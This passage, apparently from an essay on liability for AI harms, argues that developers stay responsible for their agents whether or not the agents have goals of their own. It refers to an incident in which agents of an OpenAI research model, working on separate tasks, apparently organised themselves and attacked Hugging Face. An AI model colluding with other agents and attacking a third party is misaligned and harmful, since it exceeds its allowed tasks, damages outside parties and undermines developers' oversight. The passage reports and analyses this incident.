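Whether the agents had goals of their own would make little difference to who is responsible for the harm. Employees have their own goals, and people blame them for what they do, but an employer can still be liable for harm they cause at work. There is also no obvious way to hold an AI agent to account. OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights, which protects other people but doesn't compensate Hugging Face. A developer that believed its system had its own goals would have more reason to supervise it closely and less excuse for failing to do so.

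Foreseeability matters more. In May 2026, OpenAI could perhaps have said that nobody expected agents working on separate tasks to organise themselves and attack another company. No developer that runs similar tests can still make that claim after the August reports.
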